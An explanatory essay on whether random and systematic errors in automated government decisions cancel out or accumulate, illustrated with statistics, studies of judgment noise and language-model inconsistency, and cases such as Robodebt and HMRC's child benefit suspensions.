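# Do errors in an AI's decisions accumulate or cancel out? The question for automated government

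## The question and the statistics behind it

In automated government decision-making, software rather than an official decides individual cases, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, or which application goes to an inspector. Some governments now plan to hand much of this work to AI systems that act without human intervention. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, plans to move half of its government sectors and services to such systems within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A system that decides millions of cases will get some of them wrong, however capable it is. Even if its average accuracy is high, those errors might largely cancel out, leaving the overall result about right, or they might accumulate.

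Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to calculate the 10 million payments it makes each year. The *error* in a payment is the amount paid minus the amount due under the rules, so a €30 overpayment is an error of +30 and a €30 underpayment is an error of −30.

Suppose these errors average zero, have a standard deviation of €50, and are independent. The *standard deviation* measures how far errors typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the *variance*, which is the mean of the squared distances from that average (here 50² = 2,500). Two errors are *independent* when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

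The agency's total error over a year depends on whether an overpayment to one person can offset an underpayment to another. The *net error* is the sum of all errors with their signs, so overpayments offset underpayments. In this example, it typically comes to about €158,000 over 10 million payments, or 1.6 cents per payment. The *gross error* is the sum of the sizes of all errors, with no offsetting. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it comes to about €400 million, some 2,500 times the net error.

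### Why the net error grows so slowly

Two payments are enough to show the mechanism. Call their errors e₁ and e₂. The square of their sum is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

The squares e₁² and e₂² each average 2,500 over many possible pairs of payments, since that is the variance of each error. The product e₁e₂ is positive when the errors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the positive and negative products balance exactly, and the last term averages zero. The variance of the sum is therefore 5,000, and its standard deviation is √5,000, or about €71, compared with the €100 obtained by adding the two standard deviations.

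Each further payment adds another 2,500 to the variance, and the new products again average zero. After N payments the variance is N × 2,500, which makes the standard deviation of the net error

€50 × √N

For 10 million payments, √N is about 3,162, and the net error has a standard deviation of €158,114. The average error per payment is the net error divided by N, so its standard deviation is €50 / √N, or 1.6 cents. The net error grows as the agency makes more payments, but far more slowly than the number of payments, so the average shrinks.

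| Payments | Typical net error | Typical average error | Gross error (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50 | €50 | €40 |
| 100 | €500 | €5 | €4,000 |
| 10,000 | €5,000 | 50 cents | €400,000 |
| 1 million | €50,000 | 5 cents | €40 million |
| 10 million | €158,000 | 1.6 cents | €400 million |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation. By the central limit theorem, the sum of very many independent errors is approximately normally distributed even when the individual errors are not. The agency's net error will therefore be under €158,000 in either direction in about two years out of three, and under €316,000 in about nineteen out of twenty.

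Errors cannot cancel out in the gross error, because each one counts as a positive number. With a normal distribution, the average size of an error is about 0.8 standard deviations, or €40, so the gross error over 10 million payments is about €400 million. It grows in proportion to the number of payments.

The assumption of a normal distribution affects the gross figure but not the net one. A different system might get 99 payments in 100 exactly right and the other one wrong by €500, too high or too low with equal chance. Its errors would also have a standard deviation of €50 (one hundredth of 500² is 2,500, the square of 50), so its net error over the year would again be about €158,000. But its gross error would be €50 million, an eighth of the earlier figure.

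These two systems also show that a claim of accuracy can be ambiguous. *Aggregate accuracy* may mean the average error over all decisions, and by that measure the two are equally good. It may also mean the share of decisions that are right. By that measure the second system scores 99%, while the first, with its errors spread smoothly around zero, would get only about 800 of its 10 million payments right to the cent.

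### An old result that people keep missing

The French mathematician Abraham de Moivre described the square-root relationship in 1730. Few people arrive at it by intuition, and the natural guess is that the uncertainty in a total grows in proportion to the number of things in it. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which that guess, or ignorance of the relationship, led institutions to make mistakes. The oldest is the Trial of the Pyx, the English procedure for checking newly minted coins against a standard weight. From 1150 the examiners weighed coins in batches of, say, 100 and allowed each batch to be off by 1/400 of its proper weight. Wainer reads this rule as assuming that variation grew in proportion to the number of coins. If 1/400 was a fair allowance for one coin and the coins varied independently, a batch of 100 needed only ten times the margin of a single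 coin, but the rule allowed a hundred times.

Because the tolerance was too wide, someone at the mint could pick out the coins that were too heavy, melt them down, recast them at the correct weight and keep the leftover gold, and the batch would still pass. The rule remained in force for almost 600 years.

An auditor of the benefits agency could repeat the mistake by multiplying a normal error of €50 per payment by 10 million payments and allowing a total error of €500 million. Independent errors of €50 would produce a net error of only about €158,000. A loss of €100 million would fall within the auditor's limit, although random error could not plausibly account for it.

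The same law implies that averages over small groups vary widely. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, about four times as many as one would expect if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest, so the scores don't make a case for small schools. In a school with few pupils, a handful of strong or weak ones can change the average a lot.

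Suppose two of the agency's local offices run the same software, but one handles 100 payments a year and the other handles a million. The small office's average error will typically be about €5 and the large one's about 5 cents. A ranking of offices by average error would therefore put small offices at both the top and the bottom. The best offices would owe their position to chance, so a minister could not learn from them how to reduce errors.

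### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of €158,000 depends on four conditions, and it can be far off if one of them fails. It does not require the errors to follow a normal distribution or to have the same spread. If some kinds of payment are harder to calculate than others, the variances of their errors differ, but they still add.

**The errors have no common direction.** A *random error* is one whose direction varies from case to case and averages zero over many cases. A *systematic error*, or bias, points the same way across many cases, so that averaging does not remove it. Real errors are usually a mixture, which can be written as

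error = b + r

where b is the part that the cases share and r is the part that varies around it. If the AI misreads a rule on housing costs and shaves a little off every payment, b is negative. Averaging over 10 million payments will make r all but disappear, and will leave b exactly where it was. The calculation above set b to zero.

**The errors do not influence one another or share a cause.** This condition allowed products such as e₁e₂ to drop out. The product of two payments' errors tends to be positive if the software looked up both payments in the same out-of-date table, or if it used one month's wrong figure to calculate the next month's payment. Ten million payments form about 50 trillion pairs, each of which contributes a product to the variance of the total, so the products can be ignored only if their average is extremely close to zero.

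**The errors have a bounded size.** The mathematics requires only a finite variance, which is a weaker condition, but the result needs a bound to be useful in practice. Suppose a system pays everyone correctly except that, on average, one payment in 10 million is too high or too low by about €158,000. The standard deviation per payment is again €50, so the formula gives the same typical net error as before. But there are now too few errors to cancel out. More than a third of years have no errors, and in the others one or a few enormous errors make up the entire total. A benefits agency can rule this out by capping single payments, but for other kinds of decision there may be no way to set a cap.

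**Nobody selected the cases for their errors.** The agency's errors average zero over the claims it ordinarily receives. Suppose that some applicants discover which answers on the form lead the AI to overpay, and begin to give those answers. The same software's errors still average zero over all possible forms, but no longer over the forms the agency actually receives. A test on last year's claims would not have revealed the problem, because nobody was looking for such answers then.

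A system can meet one of these conditions while failing another. It may be free of bias on average and still make errors in clusters, for example when a faulty data feed causes overpayments in one month and underpayments in the next. Its errors may also be independent of each other but biased slightly downwards. So evidence for one condition, such as a test that finds no bias on ordinary claims, does not show that the system meets the others.

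### Where the question arose in the debate on AI

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, encountered a version of this problem when training those systems. Developers often have people rate a system's answers, then adjust the system to produce more of what the raters liked. The raters make mistakes, and the question is how much those mistakes harm the finished system.

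Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between two characters. Doomimir is certain that powerful AI built by anything like current methods will have different goals from people, and he expects everyone to die as a result. Simplicia is less sure, and cites an experiment in which neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The networks still did well, provided the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings would not similarly lead to a "small performance reduction" instead of everyone's death.

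Simplicia's question is fair, but it goes beyond her evidence. The evidence concerns faulty labels among which the right answer is still the most common, while she is asking about *biased* ratings, in which the errors may all lean towards the same wrong answer. Whether the evidence applies to biased ratings depends on which kind of error human raters make and on what a more capable system learns from it. Simplicia herself is unsure how far a result about digits carries over to future AI systems. She then asks Doomimir whether he has any evidence for his own view, but Davis ends the dialogue with a mail carrier ringing the doorbell just as Doomimir is about to present it.

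A reader who commented on the dialogue asked how many errors, at what level of capability, would be enough to cause human extinction. Another reader called it a great question and said they had never seen a convincing answer, or even a good start on one.

Simplicia asks about errors that enter a system while it learns, and the commenter asks about errors the system makes when it acts. Both cases also differ from that of the benefits agency. A bookkeeper can offset a €50 overpayment against a €50 underpayment, but nothing can offset extinction. The square-root law is therefore reassuring about extinction only if errors of that kind never occur, and the law itself gives no reason to think they don't.

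### Three things that trust may mean

People who disagree about whether to trust an AI system with government decisions may want different things from it, and how much a good average result matters depends on what they want.

A finance ministry may want a **correct total**, meaning that the agency spends about as much on benefits as the ministry has set aside. Net error is the right measure for this purpose. If the four conditions hold, the ministry can be satisfied, because a discrepancy of €158,000 is trivial across 10 million payments. The error also becomes a smaller share of what the agency pays out as the agency grows.

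A claimant, a court or an ombudsman is more likely to want **fair treatment of each person**. The number of other payments does not matter to them, since the standard deviation of a single payment is €50 whether the agency makes ten payments or 10 million. A tenant who is €50 short on the rent is not helped by a stranger receiving €50 too much. Fair treatment depends on how large individual errors are and whom they affect. Gross error gives some idea of the total amount of individual error, but because it is a sum, it does not show whether many people's payments are each wrong by a few euros or a few people's are wrong by thousands.

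Finally, the public may want **no disaster**, meaning that no decision or small group of decisions does harm that later good decisions cannot make up for. Such harm is hard to imagine from a single benefit payment, but easier to imagine if the same government lets AI systems run the power supply or direct its armed forces. Net and gross error are poor measures of this risk because both can stay low every year until the disaster happens. A system with a good record may be unable to make the disastrous error, or it may not yet have encountered the case in which it would.

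## Random errors balance in the total but not for each person

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that staff errors don't balance out just because they go in both directions, although managers tend to assume they do. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, which is random error in professional work.

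*Noise* uses the example of a large insurance company, which treats its underwriters (the employees who set premiums) as interchangeable. Any two of them should quote about the same price for the same risk, but in practice their quotes differ widely. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book explains that a premium set too high loses business and one set too low loses money in claims. Undercharging one customer doesn't win back another who left over a high quote, so the costs add up even when the quotes are right on average. A company that checks only its average premium won't see these costs.

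### The insurance study

In *Noise*, an article that preceded the book, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe how they measured disagreement among professionals at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic case files. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent around half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them, without knowing that the study was about consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average. For example, assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400, which is 50% of their $800 average.

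Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. The differences were about as large among people with five or more years in the job, averaging 46% and 62%.

The book reports similar results for an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters valuing the same claim. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* illustrates the 55% difference with an example from the study, in which one underwriter might ask $9,500 a year and another $16,700.

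A study of this kind (a "noise audit") can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two people price the same risk at $9,500 and $16,700, at least one of them is wrong. The audit doesn't measure what the mistakes cost, so Kahneman and his co-authors asked executives at one organisation what it would lose if an employee valued a $100,000 case at $115,000, or at $85,000. Scaled up to a year's cases, the answers came to billions of dollars. I would treat that total as uncertain, because it rests on executives' guesses about hypothetical cases.

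A critical *Book Review* (2021) points out that nobody knows the correct premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has run its course. It adds that the market makes matters worse for the insurer, because customers shop around and the business an insurer wins is likely to be the business it has underpriced. The insurer's errors may average zero over all its quotes and still add up to a loss on the policies it sells.

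### Why errors that average zero still do harm

The insurer loses from errors in either direction. A household that receives too much in benefits may lose nothing, so the argument needs a further step before it applies to the benefits agency.

That step concerns how harm grows with the size of a shortfall. Suppose a household that is €100 short buys less food, and one that is €200 short also falls behind on the rent. Being €200 short is then more than twice as bad as being €100 short. Harm that grows faster and faster as the shortfall increases is *convex*. If the same pattern continues when a household has extra money, an extra €100 helps it less than a missing €100 hurts it.

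A simple formula with these properties is

harm = s + s²/400

where s is the shortfall in euros, and is negative for an overpayment. The number 400 is invented, and sets how sharply the curve bends.

| Payment | Harm (negative = benefit) |
|---|---|
| €200 too little | 300 |
| €100 too little | 125 |
| Correct | 0 |
| €100 too much | −75 |
| €200 too much | −100 |

If the system is equally likely to pay €100 too little or €100 too much, the average error is zero but the average harm is (125 − 75)/2 = 25. Doubling the size of each error to €200 quadruples the average harm to 100.

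When errors average zero, the first term of the formula averages zero too, leaving the average squared error divided by 400. For the agency, whose errors have a variance of 2,500, that is 6.25 per payment. Random errors therefore do about as much harm as taking €6 off each of the 10 million payments, which would total some €60 million a year. The accounts would typically show a net error of only €158,000. By Jensen's inequality, whenever harm is a convex function of the error, the average harm from varying errors is at least as high as the harm from the average error.

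The result depends on the shape of the curve. For a wealthy household the curve may be almost straight, in which case gains and losses nearly balance. If the agency later demands overpayments back from a household that has already spent them, the overpayments also do harm, and the household is in much the same position as the insurer.

Random error can help when there is also a systematic error. Suppose the software leaves every household €100 short, and landlords evict anyone who is more than €80 short. Randomly adding or subtracting €50 would save half the households from eviction. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that noise can produce a "lucky hit" when a bias exists, though they add that no organisation would rely on luck.

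### How far officials differ

Public officials disagree about as much as underwriters do. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary.

The best-known evidence comes from asylum decisions in the United States, where applicants must show that they would face persecution at home. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that the outcome depended largely on which official decided the claim. Between January 2000 and August 2004, immigration judges granted asylum to 54% of applicants in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta, according to Reason's article on the study, *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*. *Refugee Roulette* also found that the judge's gender and earlier career made a difference.

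Cities receive different mixes of applicants, which may explain some of the gap, but later figures from the government's asylum offices also show gaps within a single nationality. In the 2020 fiscal year, the New York office granted asylum to 11% of Venezuelan applicants, against a national average of 30%, according to Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*. The Houston office rejected all 14 Nicaraguans whose cases it decided, although the average grant rate for Nicaraguans was 44%. If each applicant had independently had a 44% chance, 14 refusals in a row would occur about three times in 10,000. Chance is a little more plausible than that figure suggests, because Human Rights First picked out striking cases from many offices and nationalities.

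Differences between judges in the same court are harder to explain by the mix of applicants. In San Francisco, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 3% to 91%, according to a news article that Immigration Courtside reposted. The president of the immigration judges' association discounted such statistics.

A judge who grants 3% of claims may be consistent, and her errors, if they are errors, are all in the same direction. But a clerk assigns the case at random, so for the applicant the error is random. Sibony, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, calls differences between strict and lenient people *level noise*, and day-to-day differences in the same person's judgments *occasion noise*.

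### What a consistent system could gain

The strongest case for automation is that when one system decides every claim by the same standard, an applicant's result no longer depends on which clerk handles the claim. Kahneman and his co-authors credit simple formulas with this advantage, since a formula always returns the same output for the same input. They write that in several hundred comparisons over 60 years, algorithms were more accurate than human professionals about half the time and roughly tied with them in the rest.

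In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions, in which US judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. They trained the algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released. In simulation, a policy that followed its predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

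These are upper figures from a simulation, and nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. If judges jail people because of something the file doesn't record, the jailed defendants might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and his co-authors partly addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. A lenient judge releases some people a strict judge would have jailed, so researchers can see how those people behave. This disagreement among judges helped the researchers estimate how much better an algorithm might do, and a system that applied the same standard to every case would no longer produce that evidence.

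Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict. The headline figures combine two improvements, better predictions on average and less variation in decisions on similar cases, so they don't measure the benefit of consistency alone.

### Local knowledge and shared mistakes

Officials may decide differently because they know different things. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on homelessness services in which caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, yet achieved larger gains with the more intensive services. A scoring rule based on vulnerability would have counted those decisions as errors.

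In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), an interviewer put the judges' version of this objection to Kahneman. He agreed that a decisive fact should be able to override a rule, but argued that people give too much weight to minor details and that, beyond a certain point, more information is more likely to mislead them. His insurance audit partly supports him, because everyone read the same file and so local knowledge cannot explain the disagreement. But the audit doesn't show how much officials learn from meeting an applicant in person. Replacing officials removes that knowledge along with the noise, and only a comparison of outcomes can show which matters more.

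Some lawyers would accept a good deal of variation anyway. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky cautions against drastic responses to the disparities in asylum decisions. The researchers who documented those disparities called for better training and more independent review, and didn't recommend quotas for judges.

A consistent system may also be consistently wrong. Kahneman replies that noise hides the biases of human officials, whereas a bias in an algorithm is easy to see and correct. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. Software that underpays every household by €100 would get a perfect score in a noise audit, because the audit doesn't involve comparing payments with the amounts due. Someone still has to look for the bias, using cases whose correct answers are known.

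### Language models do not always agree with themselves

Fixed formulas have the consistency that Kahneman praises, but a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, may not.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions drawn from US appeal cases to each model, 20 times each in identical words. They set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. Claude 3.5's answer about who should win changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found that they weighed the arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis.

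These results, from 2024 models, show that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer. They don't show that the models were less consistent than people, because the questions were unusually hard. In every original case, a panel of three judges had split two to one.

Newer models also give inconsistent answers on close cases. For *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 310 borderline requests under nine real policies, including tax-penalty relief and travel insurance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times and gave mixed answers on 65. GPT-5.6 Luna then decided those 65 six times each and gave the same answer every time on 45. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows more randomness than an agency would need to, and most benefit claims are presumably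 less borderline than these requests.

An agency can reduce this kind of noise by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model approves a claim in 70% of runs, a majority of 21 independent runs will approve it about 97% of the time. Majority voting does little for a claim that the model approves half the time, and if the model gives the wrong answer in most runs, voting makes that answer more likely.

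Repeating the same file is also an easy test of consistency, because two claimants in the same situation will describe it in different words, and fairness requires the same decision for both. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested models that chose between two answers and found that informal wording could reverse their choices. A single type of change reversed about 2% of the tested GPT model's choices, and one type reversed 12% of a Llama model's. In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording a model's instructions changed its verdicts more than rerunning the same instructions did. Both papers studied the grading of text, so their percentages may not apply to official decisions.

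Even an attempt to make decisions consistent can introduce variation. Yao and her co-authors showed models three similar past cases with each request, as an agency might. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and Luna's by 32.7. A claimant's result could therefore depend on which past cases the software happened to retrieve.

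In the test closest to a real public service, Pokharel and his co-authors had several models rank homeless households in St. Louis by priority for help, using real assessments from 2021 to 2024. The rankings were "extremely inconsistent" from one run to the next and from one model to another. To protect confidentiality, the researchers used only models they could run on their own machines, so the finding doesn't cover the leading commercial systems.

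### When balancing helps the individual

Errors can balance for one person who receives many small decisions. Suppose the agency pays a household every month, with independent errors of €50. Over a year, the average error is typically €50/√12, or about €14 a month. If the household has savings to draw on in bad months, the effect on it is close to that of the average error. By the harm formula above, its yearly harm falls to a twelfth, from 75 to about 6.

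A household without savings benefits little when errors balance out over several months, because it cannot pay March's rent with April's overpayment. The errors must also be independent from month to month to balance out, and they won't be if the system keeps using the same wrong date of birth. An asylum applicant may receive only one decision, in which case no later decision can offset an error.

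Compensation can do the same, provided the agency finds out whose payment was wrong. It can't identify underpaid households just by knowing that errors average zero, and appeals help only the people who make them. About €200 million of the agency's €400 million gross error consists of underpayments. The agency could fund almost all of the compensation by recovering overpayments, but it would have to demand money from households that had done nothing wrong. If it let them keep the money, compensation would cost €200 million a year. Back payments also wouldn't return a home that a family had already lost.

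## Systematic errors grow with the number of decisions

Suppose the benefits agency's software makes every payment €1 too low, on top of the random error of €50. Hardly any claimant would notice, because for a single household the random error is much larger than the bias. But over the year's 10 million payments, claimants lose €10 million to the bias, while the random errors typically add up to a net error of €158,000.

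Over n payments, a bias b adds n × b to the net error. Random error adds only about σ√n, where σ is its standard deviation. The two are equal when

n × b = σ√n, which gives n = (σ/b)²

With a bias of €1 and a standard deviation of €50, that happens at 50², or 2,500 payments.

| Payments | Net error from a €1 bias | Typical net error from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €100 | €500 |
| 2,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
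| 10,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| 1 million | €1 million | €50,000 |
| 10 million | €10 million | €158,000 |

At the agency's scale, any bias above 1.6 cents per payment affects the total more than the random errors do. A programmer who rounds every payment down to the whole euro creates a bias of about 50 cents per payment, which comes to €5 million a year.

Reducing random errors does little about this. If the agency halved them to €25, the accumulated bias would exceed the accumulated random error after only 625 payments, and the net error for the year would still be about €10 million. Households would benefit more than the ministry, because by the harm formula used earlier, random errors of €50 do about €6 of harm per payment, while a €1 shortfall does about €1. The ministry would gain more from reducing the bias.

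### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office figures the department used to check reported income covered longer periods. The department spread those figures evenly over the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the department could treat the difference as undeclared income and demand money back.

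Take someone who earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented). A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and ask for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

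Averaging puts her income A$1,000 too low in each fortnight she worked and A$1,000 too high in each fortnight she received benefits. These errors cancel exactly over the year, so a check of the yearly totals would not have found them. But she claimed nothing while she was working, so only the overestimates count towards her debt.

Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. These people are also among the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for many of those it covered.

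The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. These figures don't show how much of the money people owed. Averaging is roughly right for someone with steady earnings, and some recipients may have under-reported their income. But an average can't establish what a person earned in a given fortnight, so it could not prove a debt even where one existed.

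A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that November the government said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action, for A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily, and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

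### The UK child benefit suspensions

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), wrongly suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because of gaps in travel records. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and most must live in the UK to qualify. To find claimants who had moved abroad, HMRC asked the Home Office to match its list of claimants against airline data and pick out people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC then suspended their payments and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It says that staff, not software, decided to suspend the payments, but the data match determined whose cases the staff looked at.

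The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) lists the faults in the data. The records showed who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left the country. They covered only flights, so a claimant who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to have stayed abroad. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes a woman who flew from Belfast for a short holiday in Italy and returned through Dublin. Nobody checks passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return.

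Each of these faults makes a resident look like an emigrant. A missing record of departure has the opposite effect, so HMRC keeps paying someone who isn't entitled. That overpayment doesn't help the family whose payment has stopped.

HMRC had run a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches, of which 1,938 were people who were eligible or whom HMRC removed because payroll records pointed to a job in the UK. The matching had therefore wrongly picked out just under 1% of the sample. HMRC itself assessed that the exercise would affect less than 1% of recipients who were entitled to the money. At the pilot's rate, matching all 6.9 million families would wrongly pick out about 67,000 of them.

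Before the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped the initial check of payroll records because it had only temporary staff available and considered the check too complicated for them. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and about 22,000 in the next seven.

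By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). So about 61% of the closed cases concerned people who were entitled to the benefit. Some press accounts give a higher figure, saying that HMRC wrongly suspended child benefit for 17,048 of 23,794 families. That figure comes from evidence HMRC gave to Parliament in January 2026. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that it referred to payments resumed by the end of December. HMRC corrected the figure in March because it had mistakenly included cases it had assessed without ever opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

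That percentage is uncertain. HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence. On the other hand, HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible families who never managed to complete the form, which had 73 questions for travellers to most of Europe.

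The early counts were misleading for another reason, which is that HMRC could close a case quickly if the claimant had payslips, while the cases of people who never answered stayed open for months. At the end of December, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in only 8% of closed cases, but by February the figure was 41%. Estimating the error rate from the closed cases would have introduced a systematic error, and counting more cases of the same kind would not have corrected it.

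HMRC backdated the payments of families it found to be eligible, so the net error in their payments falls to zero over time. It also estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. The exercise therefore looks like a success in the accounts. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

### When the bias falls on one group

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) proved to be eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere in the UK. Northern Ireland had so few of the enquiries that leaving it out changes the overall percentage by only about one point. A manager who looked only at the national figure would not have seen that something was especially wrong there.

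In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, nationality partly defined the group that suffered. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a share of their childcare costs, and for years it demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who had made small mistakes. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards a bill of €11,000 and owed the other €1,000 herself. If she could prove only €900 of that payment, she could lose the full €10,000, although a proportionate correction would have been about €90.

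The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to examine. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as an input to that model. Such targeting creates a difference in outcomes even if both groups make mistakes equally often. Suppose that 5% of parents in each of two groups of 100,000 have made a small mistake, and that the authority examines 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. It will find about 100 mistakes in the first group and 500 in the second. If each mistake costs a family €10,000, the first group loses €1 million and the second loses €5 million. A parliamentary inquiry called its report on the affair *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

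The total can look right even when the biases are large, if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the benefits agency's software underpays single parents by €100 per payment, while everyone else gets the right amount on average. Single parents receive 1 million of the 10 million payments. The agency notices that its average payment is €10 too low and adds €10 to every payment. Single parents are still €90 short on each payment, a loss of €90 million a year, and everyone else receives €10 too much, which also comes to €90 million. The net error is therefore about €158,000, the same as for a system with no bias.

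Such a balance is also easily upset by a change in who receives payments, even if the software stays the same. If single parents' share of payments rose from 10% to 20%, their losses would double to €180 million while the overpayments fell to €80 million. The agency would then be underpaying by a net €100 million a year.

Real accounts can be similarly balanced. In the UK, official mistakes led to £1.2 billion of benefit underpayments and £1 billion of overpayments in 2024–25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. (DWP is the Department for Work and Pensions.) The net error is £0.2 billion and the gross error at least £2.2 billion. These totals don't show whether the mistakes were random or systematic, or whether particular groups gained or lost. To find out, the department would have to compare payments with the correct amounts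 group by group.

### Whether regular errors are easier to find and fix

Some mathematics supports Kahneman's view that a bias in an algorithm is easy to see and correct. Suppose an auditor works out the correct amount for 10,000 of the agency's payments. The average error in such a sample has a standard deviation of 50 cents, so a €1 bias would be two standard deviations from zero. Once the auditor had traced the cause, a single change to the software could remove the bias from every later payment. Random errors may have thousands of separate causes, and no single change would remove them.

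HMRC's response gives this view some support. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October 2025 and had resumed checking payroll records by the end of the month. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. A fault in the selection process had caused many of the errors, so one check could correct thousands of them.

The warning came from claimants, however, whose calls rose from early October relative to the number of open enquiries. HMRC was slow to act on it. HMRC had no direct measures of how claimants were faring, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. In the week beginning 20 October, after the problem had become apparent, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week.

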